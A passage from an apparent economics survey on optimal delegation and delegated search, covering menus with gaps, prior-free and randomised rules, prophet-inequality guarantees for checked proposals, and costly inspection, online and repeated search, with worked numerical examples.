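Leaving a gap in the allowed range can help the principal when the agent responds too weakly to the state. Suppose θ is uniform between 0 and 1 and the agent wants θ, but the principal wants 3θ − 1. Their ideal amounts have the same average, but hers run from −1 to 2 and his only from 0 to 1. Her average loss is 1/3 if he chooses freely and 3/4 under the best fixed amount. If she allows only −0.25 and 1.25, he takes the lower amount when θ is below 1/2 and the higher one otherwise, and her loss drops to 0.19. He would never pick either amount if he could choose freely. Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano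 showed in 1991 that a pair of extreme amounts is the best menu in such cases. Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo (2025), in *Generalized Delegation*, derive the same answer from a condition that also covers menus combining ranges and single points.

A gap also helps when the agent may not know the state. With b = 0.1 as before, an agent who has learned nothing wants 0.6, while the principal wants 0.5. If she removes everything between 0.5 and 0.7, he is indifferent between the two ends of the gap and takes 0.5 if he breaks the tie in her favour. That lowers her expected loss by 0.01. When he does know the state, the gap raises her loss by about 0.0007 on average. The gap therefore helps her overall if he is uninformed more than one time in sixteen. A narrower gap helps even when he is uninformed less often, because its benefit shrinks roughly in proportion to its width, while its harm shrinks with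 the cube of the width.

Semenov proves that a gap in the menu is best whenever the bias is small or medium. With a large bias, the limit on the range already rules out what an uninformed agent would choose. He compares menus with a gap to a judge's choice between acquitting and imposing a sentence within a range set by law.

If the agent has to work to learn the state, a gap in the range also gives him a reason to do so, because it removes the option he would choose without learning it. Ball and Gao show that the principal may then prefer an agent with a small bias to one with none. An uninformed agent with no bias wants 0.5, as she does, so a gap around 0.5 pushes him to an amount that is wrong for both. An uninformed agent with a bias of 0.1 wants 0.6, and a gap around 0.6 pushes him to 0.5, her own favourite, so she can penalise him for not learning the state without hurting herself.

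A principal may prefer an agent who can learn less. Suppose b = 0.2, the agent can tell only whether θ is above or below 1/2, and the principal allows him to choose 0.25 or 0.75. In the lower half he wants 0.45 and takes 0.25, the closer option. In the upper half he wants 0.95 and takes 0.75. Her expected loss is 1/48, or about 0.021, compared with 0.029 from the best menu for an agent who sees θ exactly. Given the same two options, that better-informed agent would take 0.75 whenever θ was above 0.3. Anesi and Seidmann (2011), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, prove that if there are at least four states, then for every intermediate bias the principal prefers some agent who cannot tell certain states apart to one who can distinguish them all.

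They also show how much a gap can help when there are few states. Suppose θ is either 0 or 1 with equal probability and b = 0.6. The principal's expected loss is 0.36 if the agent chooses freely and 0.25 if she fixes the amount at 1/2. Now suppose she offers only 0.1 and 1.1. In state 0 the agent wants 0.6, so he is indifferent between the two and takes 0.1. In state 1 he takes 1.1. Each choice is 0.1 more than she wants, so her loss is 0.01. She never wants as much as 1.1, but if she offered 1 instead, he would take it in both states. Anesi and Seidmann suggest that academic tenure may work like this. A university that makes its deans offer good candidates overly generous terms gives the deans a reason to dismiss weak ones.

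### Choosing without a prior

All these menus depend on how likely the principal thinks each state is. In *Delegation without Priors*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a principal who knows only that θ lies between 0 and 1. She judges a rule by her average loss in whichever state is worst for her. The agent again wants θ + b.

If the principal must settle on one menu in advance, she cannot guarantee a loss below the smaller of b² and 1/4. Any menu on which the agent's choice varies with the state gives her a loss of at least b² in some state. Any fixed amount is at least 1/2 away from one end of the range, where her loss is at least 1/4. He and colleagues therefore recommend allowing every amount from 0 to 1 if b is at most 1/2, and otherwise fixing 1/2. For b up to 1/2, a cap of 1 − b offers the same guarantee, since the agent's choice is then never more than b away from θ. A principal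 who is unsure whether the state is uniform can therefore use the cap without weakening her guarantee.

She can improve the guarantee by drawing the menu at random and showing it to the agent before he chooses. When b = 1/2, no single menu guarantees a loss below 1/4. She can instead allow only 0.25 with probability 1/3 and anything from 0.5 to 1 with probability 2/3. The first menu does badly in high states and the second in low ones, so mixing them keeps her average loss to at most 3/16 in every state.

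He and colleagues prove that the best rule of this kind always includes a default amount,

a₀ = b(1 − ½e^(1 − 1/b)),

and always excludes everything between a₀ and 2b − a₀. Some draws also allow a range above this gap, with a floor and a ceiling that vary from draw to draw. In state 0 the agent wants b, which is exactly halfway between the two ends of the gap, so he stays at the default. In higher states he wants more and will cross the gap if the draw lets him.

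Her worst-case loss under this rule is a₀². For b = 0.5 that is 0.166, compared with 0.25 for the best single menu. For b = 0.3 it is 0.081 compared with 0.090, and for b = 0.1 the difference is negligible. Random menus are therefore useful mainly when the bias is large. With a uniform prior, delegating stops helping at b = 1/2, but under the worst-case standard it still helps a little at b = 0.8, where the loss is 0.239 instead of 0.25.

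The gain from randomising depends on the principal having no prior. If she has a prior whose density does not fall too steeply, a single range also beats every random rule. Randomising also requires stronger commitment, because she has to abide by draws she may regret, and the agent has to believe she draws them honestly. However, she does not need to know the bias b exactly. Work by He and colleagues shows that if she knows only an upper limit on the bias, the best rule is the one designed for that limit, even if the bias varies with the state.

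They suggest that this may help explain why firms' capital spending tends to be either very low or fairly high. Headquarters keeps a division's spending at its usual level until a project clears a hurdle, then releases a much larger budget. Economists usually attribute the same pattern to the fixed costs of changing a firm's equipment, and we cannot tell from the pattern alone which explanation is right.

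## Delegated search, where the principal checks one proposal

When a principal cannot check anything, she must accept whatever a biased agent picks from her menu, and no menu guarantees her a fixed share of F. Often, though, she can check the one option he proposes. A competition authority cannot list every merger that companies might attempt, but it can study the one they propose. A university can read the file of the candidate a department wants to hire.

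Armstrong and Vickers modelled this situation, and Kleinberg and Kleinberg later asked how much the principal loses in it. The agent sees n options, where option i is worth X_i to the principal and Y_i to him. Before he sees them, the principal announces which options she will accept, and if he proposes any other, both get 0. In Kleinberg and Kleinberg's version no payoff is negative, so the agent never does worse by proposing an acceptable option than by proposing nothing.

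### Why one proposal is enough

Kleinberg and Kleinberg show that the principal cannot do better with a longer procedure, such as asking for a ranked list or a report on everything the agent saw, if she checks only the option she ends up with.

The reason is the same as for menus, where asking for a report and promising to act on it is equivalent to letting the agent choose. The principal can collect all the options that the longer procedure could lead to and accept any proposal from that collection. The agent could already bring about any of these options by giving the right answers, so he proposes the one he would have steered her to under the longer procedure. Bechtel and Dughmi extend the argument to procedures that involve chance, where the collection consists of lotteries.

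The argument fails if the principal can check several options before choosing. In Armstrong and Vickers's example, she knows that the agent has exactly two projects. She can demand to see both, refuse everything if he brings only one, and pick her favourite, which gives her F. If she could check only the project she picked, he would show her the one he likes and invent a worse one to go with it.

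### Half of the full-information payoff

Kleinberg and Kleinberg's guarantee of half of F holds no matter how biased the agent is, as long as the options' payoffs to the principal are independent and never negative. Their proof adapts one that the statistician Ester Samuel-Cahn published in 1984 for a different problem.

Let M be the principal's payoff from the option that is best for her, so that F = E[M], and let θ be the median of M. Suppose for now that M never equals θ, so it is above or below θ with probability 1/2 each. The principal announces that she will accept any option worth at least θ to her. The *surplus* S_i of option i is X_i − θ if that is positive and 0 otherwise.

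F cannot be very large compared with θ and the surpluses:

F ≤ θ + E[S_1] + E[S_2] + … + E[S_n].

If the best option is worth less than θ, the inequality holds because the right-hand side is at least θ. If it is worth more, M equals θ plus that option's surplus, and the other surpluses can only add to the right-hand side.

Half the time, at least one option clears the threshold, and the agent proposes one that does because he gets nothing from proposing any other. The principal then receives at least θ, which contributes at least θ/2 to her average.

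She also receives the surplus of whatever he proposes. When several options clear the threshold, he may well propose the one with the smallest surplus. But when only option i clears it, he has to propose option i, whatever he thinks of it, and she gets the whole of S_i. For that to happen, all the other options must fall short. The chance of this is at least the chance that all n options fall short, which is 1/2. Because payoffs are independent, it doesn't depend on how large X_i is. The occasions when option i is alone above the threshold therefore contribute at least half of E[S_i]. These occasions never overlap for different options, so the contributions add up:

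D ≥ θ/2 + (E[S_1] + … + E[S_n])/2 ≥ F/2.

If M sometimes equals θ exactly, accepting "at least θ" may let something through more than half the time, while accepting only "more than θ" may do so less than half the time. The principal can choose between the two rules at random, with weights that make the chance of letting something through exactly half. The proof then applies to the weighted average of the two rules. The better rule does at least as well as that average, so the principal can announce that rule without randomizing.

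The principal can use this rule without knowing what the agent wants, because the calculation doesn't depend on his payoffs. She does need to know roughly how good the best of his n options is likely to be, but the threshold doesn't have to be exact. If some option clears it with probability p instead of 1/2, then by the same steps she gets at least the smaller of p and 1 − p, multiplied by F. For example, a threshold that some option clears only 30 per cent of the time still guarantees her 0.3F.

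### What this means for the gain ratio

If the principal can tell the options apart by name, she can also announce that she will accept only her best fixed option, and get B. Choosing the better of the two rules gives

D/B ≥ the larger of 1 and F/(2B).

The ratio F/B can grow with the number of options, and when the principal checks the proposal, D/B is at least half of F/B whatever the agent's bias. She does better still in the prize example, where each of n options pays 1 with probability 1/n. She accepts only prizes, so the agent proposes one whenever there is one. All prizes are worth the same to her, so D equals F whichever one he chooses, even if his bias would have cancelled the whole gain from an unchecked menu.

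The table shows gain ratios for ten independent options with the same distribution and two types of agent. One agent's tastes are unrelated to the principal's payoffs, while the other always proposes the acceptable option that is worth least to her. In each case the principal uses the best single threshold for the agent she faces.

| Payoff of each option | F/B | Agent with unrelated tastes | Agent with opposed tastes | Guaranteed |
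|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 1.82 | 1.66 | 1.57 | 1 |
| Exponential | 2.93 | 2.34 | 2.07 | 1.46 |
| Pareto, tail index 2 | 4.68 | 3.47 | 2.99 | 2.34 |
| 1 with probability 1/10, otherwise 0 | 6.51 | 6.51 | 6.51 | 3.26 |

For the uniform distribution, the theorem guarantees her only half of F, which is less than the B she could get by naming an option herself. But by accepting only options worth at least 0.77, she gets over 50 per cent more than B, even from the agent with opposed tastes. At least one of the ten options is worth that much 93 per cent of the time.

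### When checking does not help

The guarantee of one half cannot be improved in general. Bechtel and Dughmi show this with an example in which delegation also gains the principal nothing. One option always gives the principal 1. The other gives 1/ε with a small probability ε and otherwise nothing, for instance 100 with probability 1/100. Both average 1, so B = 1. The agent gets 1 from the sure option and nothing from the other.

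If the principal accepts either option, the agent proposes the sure one every time and she gets 1. If she accepts only the 100, she gets it one time in a hundred, which also averages 1. With full information she would get 100 when it is available and 1 otherwise, so F = 2 − ε, or 1.99. D is therefore 1, which is just over half of F, as the theorem requires, and no larger than B. She can't get the rare payoff whenever it is available and the sure one otherwise, because if she accepts the sure option, the agent proposes it even when the rare one is available.

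Whether a lottery helps the principal depends on how little the agent likes the rare option. Suppose he gets 0.99 from it instead of nothing. The principal can announce that she will always approve the rare option and will approve the sure one with probability 0.98. When the rare option is available, the agent now prefers to propose it, because it gives him 0.99 and proposing the sure option gives him 0.98 on average. When it isn't available, she still gets the sure option 98 per cent of the time. Her average is 1 + 0.99 × 0.98, or about 1.97, which is nearly all of F. Without a lottery, no rule for accepting or rejecting proposals gives her more than 1. If the agent gets nothing from the rare option, Bechtel and Dughmi prove that no lottery gives her more than 1 either.

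Independence matters as well. Suppose a division can build a plant in any of ten sizes up to some limit that only it knows. Size j is worth 2^j to the firm, but the division prefers smaller plants. The largest feasible size is k with probability 1/2^k, and with the small remaining probability nothing is feasible. With full information the firm would build the largest feasible plant, and each size would contribute 2^k × 1/2^k = 1 to its average, so F = 10. Under delegation, the division proposes the smallest size on the firm's approved list, which is feasible whenever any size on the list is. Every list is therefore worth the same as its smallest entry alone, and D = B, which is just under 2. With more sizes, F grows without limit while D stays below 2. Bechtel and Dughmi leave open what a principal can secure when payoffs are not independent, and this example shows that any such guarantee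 would have to exclude some kinds of dependence.

The guarantee that the gain ratio is at least 1 also requires that the principal can name particular options, which she can't do with the random draws in Kleinberg and Kleinberg's main model. They construct a case in which a draw is nearly always worth about 1 to her and very rarely worth a huge amount, and the agent prefers the ordinary draws. With two draws and suitable numbers, a single draw averages 1.5, F is about 2, and no rule gives her more than about 1.25. She would do better taking the agent's first draw, but she can't tell which one that was. With many draws, the most any rule gives her and the average of a single draw both fall towards 1 while F stays near 2, so the guarantee of half of F can't be improved for identically distributed options either.

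### The agent's preferences as a queue

A gambler sees n independent random values one at a time. After each, she must either take it and stop or give it up for good. A *prophet* sees all the values in advance and takes the highest. A *prophet inequality* is a bound on how much worse the gambler does than the prophet. Under the classic one, from the late 1970s, she can average at least half of what the prophet averages. Samuel-Cahn showed that she can do this by taking the first value above the median of the distribution of the highest value.

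Delegated search becomes this problem when the options are lined up in the agent's order of preference, starting with his favourite. Under any acceptance rule, he proposes the first acceptable option in the line, which is the one a gambler using the same rule would take if the options reached her in that order. Kleinberg and Kleinberg formalize this by having an option worth y to the agent arrive at time e^(−y), so the options he likes more arrive earlier. The prophet's payoff is F.

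In the ordinary gambling problem, the order of the options has nothing to do with their values, but an agent's order may depend on all of them. If each option's payoffs to the two parties add up to the same constant, the acceptable option that is worst for the principal always arrives first. Bechtel and Dughmi therefore need prophet inequalities that hold even against an *almighty adversary*, who knows every value before choosing the order. The guarantee for Samuel-Cahn's threshold holds against this adversary because its proof relies only on cases where exactly one option clears the threshold, and in those cases the order doesn't matter.

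Stronger prophet inequalities guarantee the principal more than half of F, but under narrower conditions. Suppose the n options are independent draws from one continuous distribution, and the agent's payoff from each option is independent of hers. Kleinberg and Kleinberg show that a threshold then secures her at least 1 − 1/e of F, or about 63 per cent. She sets the threshold so that each draw falls below it with probability e^(−1/n), which means that all n fall below it with probability 1/e. Because the two payoffs are independent, the agent's proposal is in effect a random pick from the draws that clear the threshold.

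Her average is at least 63 per cent of F because, at every x, her chance of getting more than x is at least 63 per cent of the chance that M exceeds x. If x is below the threshold, her chance is about 63 per cent, and the chance that M exceeds x is at most 100 per cent. If x is above the threshold, her chance is 0.63 times the probability that a draw which clears the threshold also exceeds x. That probability is P(X > x)/(1 − e^(−1/n)), which is more than n × P(X > x), and so more than the chance that M exceeds x.

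No rule based only on her own payoff can guarantee her more under these conditions. In Kleinberg and Kleinberg's example for this case, every draw is worth 1 except for rare jackpots, which raise F from 1 to about 2.39. Accepting only jackpots gives her about 1.39, and accepting everything gives her about 1 when there are many draws. The best she can do is accept every jackpot and roughly one in n ordinary draws, which gives her about 1.51.

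If the principal can also see what the proposed option is worth to the agent, the guarantee rises to about 0.745 of F when there are many draws. She now demands more of an option the more he likes it. If she refuses an option he loves, he probably has others he would be willing to propose, but if she refuses one he barely likes, he may have nothing else to propose. A gambler should likewise be choosier at the start, when many values are still to come, than at the end. For n draws the proven share is 0.745 × (1 − 6/n), which exceeds 63 per cent only when there are at least 40 draws.

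### The best rule when the principal knows the odds

Kleinberg and Kleinberg want a simple rule that is never too bad, while Armstrong and Vickers look for the best possible rule given what the principal knows about the distribution of payoffs. Armstrong and Vickers began with a question about mergers. Suppose two companies can merge in a way that raises profits by 10 and costs consumers 2, or in another way that raises profits by 5 and gains consumers 5. The second merger is better overall because its total gain is 10, compared with 8 for the first. If the authority approves any merger with a positive total, the companies will propose the first, which is more profitable. If it approves only mergers that don't harm consumers, they will propose the second. An authority that cares about the total may therefore do better by acting as though it cared only about consumers. But this stricter rule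 does worse when the first merger is the only one possible, because it blocks a gain of 8.

Armstrong and Vickers prove that when projects are independent draws from one distribution, the best deterministic rule accepts a project worth u to the agent only if it is worth at least r(u) to the principal. If the agent may have more than one project, the principal should reject some that are better for her than nothing. She loses almost nothing by rejecting projects that are barely worth having, and doing so sometimes leads the agent to propose one that is much better for her.

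The minimum is easy to work out in one of their examples. The number of projects follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ, so learning that one project exists gives no information about how many others there are. Each project's value to the agent is uniform between 0 and 1. Its value to the principal, who cares only about her own payoff, is independent of this and uniform between −1 and 1.

At the minimum, she should be indifferent between accepting a project and refusing it. If she refuses a project worth u to the agent, he falls back on the projects he values at less than u. So r(u) is what she expects to get when he has only those. Raise u by a small amount du. With probability μ × du × (1 − r)/2, he now has one more project that she would accept, and it is worth (1 − r)/2 more than r on average. Hence

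r′(u) = μ(1 − r)²/4, with r(0) = 0,

and the solution is r(u) = μu/(4 + μu). An average of four projects gives r(1) = 1/2, so she should refuse the agent's dream project unless it is worth at least 0.5 to her. At u = 1 the fallback includes all the projects there are, so r(1) = μ/(4 + μ) is also her average payoff from the whole arrangement.

The table compares her average payoff under this rule with what she gets from simpler ones.

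| Average number of projects | Accept anything worth more than 0 | Best single threshold | Best rule r(u) | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.199 | 0.200 | 0.213 |
| 4 | 0.432 | 0.491 | 0.500 | 0.568 |
| 20 | 0.500 | 0.808 | 0.833 | 0.900 |

A principal who accepts anything better than nothing never gets more than 0.5 on average, because the agent's favourite among the acceptable projects is no better for her than a random one. To benefit from more projects, she has to become stricter as their number rises. A single threshold does almost as well as the best rule in this example, partly because the payoffs are independent of each other and evenly spread.

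Armstrong and Vickers find that the best rule is more lenient when the principal puts some weight on the agent's payoff. If she values the agent's payoff as much as her own and expects four projects, the best rule in the same example is to accept any project worth at least 0 to her. For a competition authority that wants the highest total gain, this means approving any merger that doesn't harm consumers. The authority should allow some mergers that harm consumers a little if it expects fewer possible mergers, and should require that consumers gain if it expects more. In Armstrong and Vickers's numerical examples, the best rule is also more lenient when projects that are good for the agent tend to be good for the principal.

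All of these rules require the principal to commit to them. If the agent says he has nothing acceptable, she will be tempted to relax them, and if he expects that, he will propose his favourite from the start.

### Minimising regret without a prior

The principal can set any of these thresholds only if she has some idea of how many options the agent has and what they are worth. Hajiaghayi and Shin note that, with a single agent, no rule that ignores the distribution can guarantee a constant share of F. For example, if she always rejects projects worth 0.1, she gets nothing when the agent has no others. If she always accepts them, the agent may propose one and hide a project worth 1, which leaves her with a tenth of F.

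Guo and Shmaya (2023), in *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, instead measure the principal's loss as *regret*, the value to her of the best available project minus what she gets on average under her rule. They describe regret as "money left on the table" because of the agent's private information. She chooses the rule whose regret is smallest in the worst case. Suppose payoffs to both parties lie between 0 and 1, and the agent proposes a project worth 1 to him and 1/2 to her. If she accepts it, he may be hiding another worth 1 to her, and her regret is 1/2. If she rejects it, it may be his only project, and her regret is also 1/2. No rule that simply accepts or rejects can therefore guarantee regret below 1/2, and accepting every project worth at least 1/2 to her ensures that her regret never exceeds 1/2.

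Randomising approval lowers the principal's worst-case regret if the agent always has something to gain from her favourite project. Suppose every project is worth at least 1/2 to him. The best rule then has two tiers. She always accepts a project worth at least 2/3 to her, and she approves any other with probability 1/(2u), where u is its value to him. A lower-tier project therefore gives him exactly 1/2 on average however much he likes it, so he can do at least as well by proposing a top-tier project if he has one. Her regret from a top-tier project is at most 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. She approves a lower-tier project at least half the time, so her expected regret there is at most half of 2/3, which is also 1/3.

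Like Armstrong and Vickers's exact rule, this one is stricter on projects that the agent likes a lot, but only in the lower tier. The bar for approval with certainty is the same for all projects, whereas in their main examples it rises with the agent's payoff.

She does better still if the agent may propose two projects and she can check both. Suppose again that some projects may be worth nothing to him. If he proposes only a project worth 1 to him and 1/2 to her, she approves it half the time. If he adds one worth 1 to her and nothing to him, she tosses a coin between them. He gets 1/2 on average either way, so he has no reason to hide her favourite, and her regret is 1/4 in both cases. Guo and Shmaya prove that no rule can guarantee a regret below 1/4 here, even if she can see more than two projects. With a single proposal, the lowest regret she can guarantee is 1/2. When every project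 is worth at least 1/2 to him, a second proposal cuts her worst-case regret from 1/3 to about 0.17.

To get this benefit, she must sometimes accept the worse of two proposed projects. If she can commit to rejecting every project but not to accepting the worse one, a second proposal adds nothing and she is back to the two-tier rule.

Armstrong and Vickers doubt that principals can commit to approving projects at random, and note that doing so gains the principal nothing if the agent can propose another project after a refusal. Guo and Shmaya reply that an organisation's procedures can have the same effect as a lottery. They cite a 1986 survey of twelve large manufacturers, which describes an employee who has several ways of saving energy but can propose only one. A small project needs approval only from his division. A larger one goes to a corporate committee, where it needs enthusiastic backing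 that cost-cutting projects seldom get, so he proposes the small one. His chances of approval fall as the project grows, as the two-tier rule requires if managers like large projects. The example is hypothetical, however, and a firm might send large projects to a committee simply because mistakes on them cost more.

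## Search costs, checking costs and other changes to delegated search

A principal who checks one proposal can secure half of F, but this result assumes that checking costs her nothing, that the agent sees every option at once and without effort, that the principal knows the distributions, and that one agent proposes one option. Relaxing just one of these assumptions can leave her with no fixed share of F, or with no more than B.

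### Checking costs money

Suppose that inspecting option i costs the principal c_i, and that the agent can lie about any option she doesn't inspect. She may inspect any number of options, including ones he didn't propose, and she may also take an option without inspecting it. Hajiaghayi and colleagues built their model for this case, though their example of an unchecked recommendation assumed free inspections.

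When the principal bears the cost of inspecting options, she can no longer count on any fixed share of F, the payoff she would expect if she always got the best option. Suppose there are n options, each worth n with probability 1/n and otherwise nothing, and each inspection costs n. Inspecting never gains her more than it costs, and if she never inspects, an agent with a favourite option will name it whatever the options turn out to be worth. She therefore gets B = 1, the expected value of any single option, while F is 6.5 for ten options and 63 for a hundred. For this reason, Hajiaghayi and colleagues compare her payoff with what she would get from the best rule she could choose without knowing the agent's preferences, if those preferences turned out to be the worst ones for her.

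A principal who ignores the agent and inspects options herself can do far worse than under that best rule. Suppose a hundred options each pay 1 with probability 1/100, and an inspection costs 0.02. An inspection brings in only 0.01 on average, so on her own she does best to take an option blindly, which gives her the same 0.01 without the fee. An agent can point her to a prize whenever there is one, which is 63 per cent of the time, and she then pays for a single inspection. She averages 0.62, or 62 times B.

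Asking for one proposal and always inspecting it can also leave the principal worse off than taking an option without inspecting it. If each option pays 1 or 0 with equal probability and an inspection costs 1, she never makes a profit by inspecting, but she gets an average of 1/2 by taking an option blindly.

Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that if consulting the agent is free, the better of these two rules secures at least a third of the best rule's payoff:

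- take the best fixed option without inspecting it;
- ask for one proposal, inspect it, and accept it if its value minus the cost of inspection clears a threshold.

Write (z)⁺ for z when z is positive and for 0 otherwise. Their proof starts from an upper bound on what any rule can achieve against the worst agent:

D ≤ max over i of E[X_i] + E[max over i of (X_i − c_i)⁺].

The first term is B. The second, N, is what she would get if she knew every payoff and paid only to inspect the option she took.

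To see why the bound holds, suppose she ends up taking option i. If she inspected something at least as expensive to inspect as i, she has at most X_i − c_i left after costs, so these cases contribute at most N. Otherwise she inspected only cheaper options, or none. Now suppose the agent always prefers options that are cheaper to inspect. He then steers her to i after only cheaper inspections, or none, only if he cannot steer her to a cheaper option in the same way. Whether he can depends on the inspections she would make, none of which is of i. The value of i therefore has no effect on whether she takes it, so in these cases it is worth its ordinary average, which is at most B.

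The unchecked recommendation worth almost n times B is consistent with this bound because the principal inspected all the other options before taking it, so its value counts towards N.

Taking the best fixed option gives her B. The inspected proposal gives her at least N/2, because the guarantee of one half applies to payoffs net of inspection costs. If B is at least N/2, then B + N is at most 3B. Otherwise, B + N is less than 3 × N/2. So the better of the two rules gets at least a third of B + N. The gain ratio is at least N/(2B), so she still gains a lot when prizes are rare and inspection costs are small compared with the prizes.

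An example shows that this way of choosing between the two rules cannot guarantee more than a third. Two options each pay 100 with probability 1/100 and are free to inspect. A third always pays 1 and costs 1 to inspect. The principal could inspect the first two and, if neither pays, take the third without inspecting it, which averages 2.97. But N is 1.99, so the guaranteed N/2 is just under 1, and she chooses a fixed option worth 1, about a third of 2.97. The inspected proposal would have given her 1.99, because both prizes are worth the same to her. Part of the shortfall therefore arises because she compares the guaranteed payoff from one rule with the actual payoff from the other.

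If every inspection costs the same, the guaranteed share rises to a half. The principal gets at most B from a rule that ever accepts an option without inspecting it, if the agent strongly prefers that option, and at most N from a rule that always inspects first.

The agent may also charge for his advice. A fee equal to a quarter of N lowers the guaranteed share from a third to a quarter, and a fee of 0.4N lowers it to a seventh. If N minus the fee is no more than she could earn by searching alone, she can ignore him and still get about half of the best rule's payoff. Hajiaghayi and colleagues leave the fees in between as an open problem.

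### Searching costs effort

*Delegated Pandora's box* studies options whose value is unknown until someone opens them, and no one can choose an unopened option. In its main model, the principal and the agent each bear the cost of every option the agent opens. The benchmark is what the principal would earn by opening options herself at the same cost.

In the ten-option version of the example where her share of this benchmark shrinks like 1/n, opening an option costs 0.99. An opened option pays the principal 10 with probability 1/10 and, independently, pays the agent 1,000 with probability 1/1,000. Opening an option is therefore worth 0.01 on average to each of them. If the principal could search for herself, she would open options until she found a 10 or ran out, which would take about 6.5 openings on average and earn her 0.065.

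When the principal delegates, she would like to accept only options worth 10 to her. But then she would accept only one in ten of the options worth 1,000 to the agent, so opening an option would bring him 0.1 on average and cost him 0.99, and he would open none. To get him to open an option, she has to promise to accept it whenever it is worth 1,000 to him, even if it is worth nothing to her.

He then keeps opening options in search of his own prize, which he almost never finds, so each option she allows adds to her costs. If she allows two, the chance that at least one is a 10 is 0.19, which is worth 1.9 to her, but opening both costs 1.98. She does best to allow only one, which earns her about 0.01, the same as the best fixed option. The gain ratio is therefore about 1, and her share of the benchmark is about 15 per cent. In the version with a hundred options, her share is below 2 per cent.

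The problem arises because the agent can find an option that is good for him but not for the principal. If each option either pays both parties known amounts or pays neither, the principal can still secure a constant share of what she would get by searching herself. Kleinberg and Kleinberg proved this for a principal who takes one option, and *Delegated Pandora's box* extends it to some cases in which she takes several.

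Another remedy is for the principal to bear all the costs of opening options. She can then insist on options that are good for her, because the agent loses nothing by looking. But he may now open far too many, and in one example her share still shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^(1/4). Even cutting both parties' search costs to 1/√n of the original amount is not enough, because in some examples her share still shrinks like 1/√n.

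The two changes do work in combination. If the principal pays for everything and the agent can search at half her cost, as an experienced contractor might, the principal gets at least half of what she would have earned by searching herself at full cost. A threshold may lose her half of the surplus above it, so her costs must also fall by half for the rest to cover them.

The principal can also do without the discount if she can choose how much of each option's cost the agent bears. *Delegated Pandora's box* proves that this guarantees her a constant share of what she would earn searching alone, under many constraints. It can also give her more than she would earn alone. If she and the agent place the same value on each option, she can make him bear the whole cost of the search, and he will still search exactly as she would have.

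### Options appear one at a time

An investment adviser may have to recommend a fund before he knows what options will come up next week. In *Delegated Online Search*, the agent sees one option per round and must either propose it or give it up for good. If the principal refuses his proposal, both get nothing.

A two-round example shows how the chance to wait works against her.

| Round | Probability | Worth to the agent | Worth to the principal |
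|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 16 | 4 |

Choosing for herself, she would take the option worth 8 to her if it appeared and otherwise wait for round 2, averaging 5 overall. Her best fixed option is whatever round 2 brings, which averages 4, so B = 4. If she accepts the option worth 16 to the agent, he expects at least 4 from waiting and passes up the 8, which is worth only 3 to him. If she accepts only the 8 and the option worth 2 to him, he expects 1.5 from waiting, so he proposes the 8 when he sees it and she averages 4.25. She can raise her average to 4.53 with a lottery, by also accepting, with probability 3/8, the option worth 16 to him. He then expects exactly 3 from waiting, and still proposes the 8 as long as he breaks the tie in her favour.

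With many rounds, she may gain almost nothing. She can always get B by accepting only what appears in the round with the highest average, and B is at least F/n because no option pays less than zero. *Delegated Online Search* proves that in the worst case she can get no more than a constant multiple of F/n.

In the paper's example, each option is worth 1 to the principal with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise. The agent's payoff is independent of hers and equally likely to be n⁴, n⁸, and so on up to n^(4n). With ten rounds (n = 10), each step up multiplies his payoff by 10,000, so even a slim chance of a better option later makes him wait. She can stop him from waiting only by refusing later options, and then she loses any that are worth 1 to her. Her payoff is of order 1/n, although searching on her own she would find an option worth 1 at least 63 per cent of the time.

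If the agent can see k rounds ahead or propose up to k options, the principal's share in the worst case rises to order k/n. She also does better if the agent's payoffs vary less. If α is the ratio of his largest possible payoff to his smallest, she can secure a share of order log log α / log α, and no rule can guarantee a larger order. To do this, she sorts the options into groups in which the agent's payoffs are similar and accepts only options from the group that is best for her, so he has little reason to wait. For a fixed α, this share does not shrink as the number of rounds grows, so in the prize example her gain over B grows in proportion to n.

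Another measure is how far the parties disagree. If each option's value to one party is within a factor β of its value to the other, the principal can secure a share of order 1/log β, and no rule can guarantee more than order log log β / log β. These guarantees assume that she can see what a proposed option is worth to the agent. If she cannot see this but knows the distribution of his payoffs, the guarantee in terms of α is roughly 1/√α. If she doesn't know the distribution either, it drops to order 1/α.

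### The principal doesn't know the distributions

A principal who doesn't know the distributions has no guarantee of any constant share of F if she delegates once to one agent, but she may be able to learn them by delegating many times. *Regret Analysis of Repeated Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who keeps hiring through a platform such as Upwork. The client wants good workers, but the platform prefers fast ones because they are soon free for the next job. The client can set requirements, such as a certificate, and adjust them after seeing whom the platform recommends.

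Suppose first that the options pay the same in every round and the agent thinks only about the current one. The principal can start by accepting anything, then demand something better than the last proposal until the agent has nothing to offer. With K options, she learns the best one within about K rounds and can insist on it from then on. If there are many options, she can instead search for the right threshold as a seller searches for the highest price a buyer will pay. Her total loss over T rounds then grows only like log log T, so her average payoff approaches F.

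If the payoffs vary from round to round, she can learn which acceptance rule works best on average. Under a regularity condition, her total loss over T rounds, compared with using that rule from the start, is of order √(T log T), so her average loss per round shrinks towards zero as T grows. But the best rule may get her only half of F, and repetition doesn't close that gap.

An agent who cares about later rounds has a reason to hide options that are good for the principal, because she will lower her threshold if she concludes that they don't exist. Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that if the agent values the future as much as the present, no method can bring the principal's loss per round to zero in every case.

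If the agent is impatient, the principal can deter him from hiding options by reacting slowly. Suppose that payoffs are at most 1, that each round is worth 10 per cent less to him than the one before, and that every option is worth at least 0.1 to him. If he withholds an acceptable option, he loses at least 0.1 today. If she responds only after d rounds, everything he could gain from misleading her is worth at most 10 × 0.9^d. This is less than 0.1 once d reaches 44, so a delay of 44 rounds removes his reason to hide anything. The delay must be longer if he is more patient or if some options are worth very little to him.

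### The agent proposes several options at once

A committee may fund several projects, and a firm may buy a set of machines. The payoffs of the chosen options add up, and a constraint determines which sets are possible. The constraint is *downward-closed* if removing options from a possible set always leaves a possible set. A budget is downward-closed, since buying less never exceeds it.

A *matroid* is a downward-closed constraint in which, whenever one allowed set has more members than another, some member of the larger set can be added to the smaller one. "At most two options" is a matroid, and so is "at most one from each department". A budget usually isn't a matroid. With a budget of 3, you can buy either one item costing 3 or two items costing 1 and 2, but you can't add either of the two cheaper items to the first.

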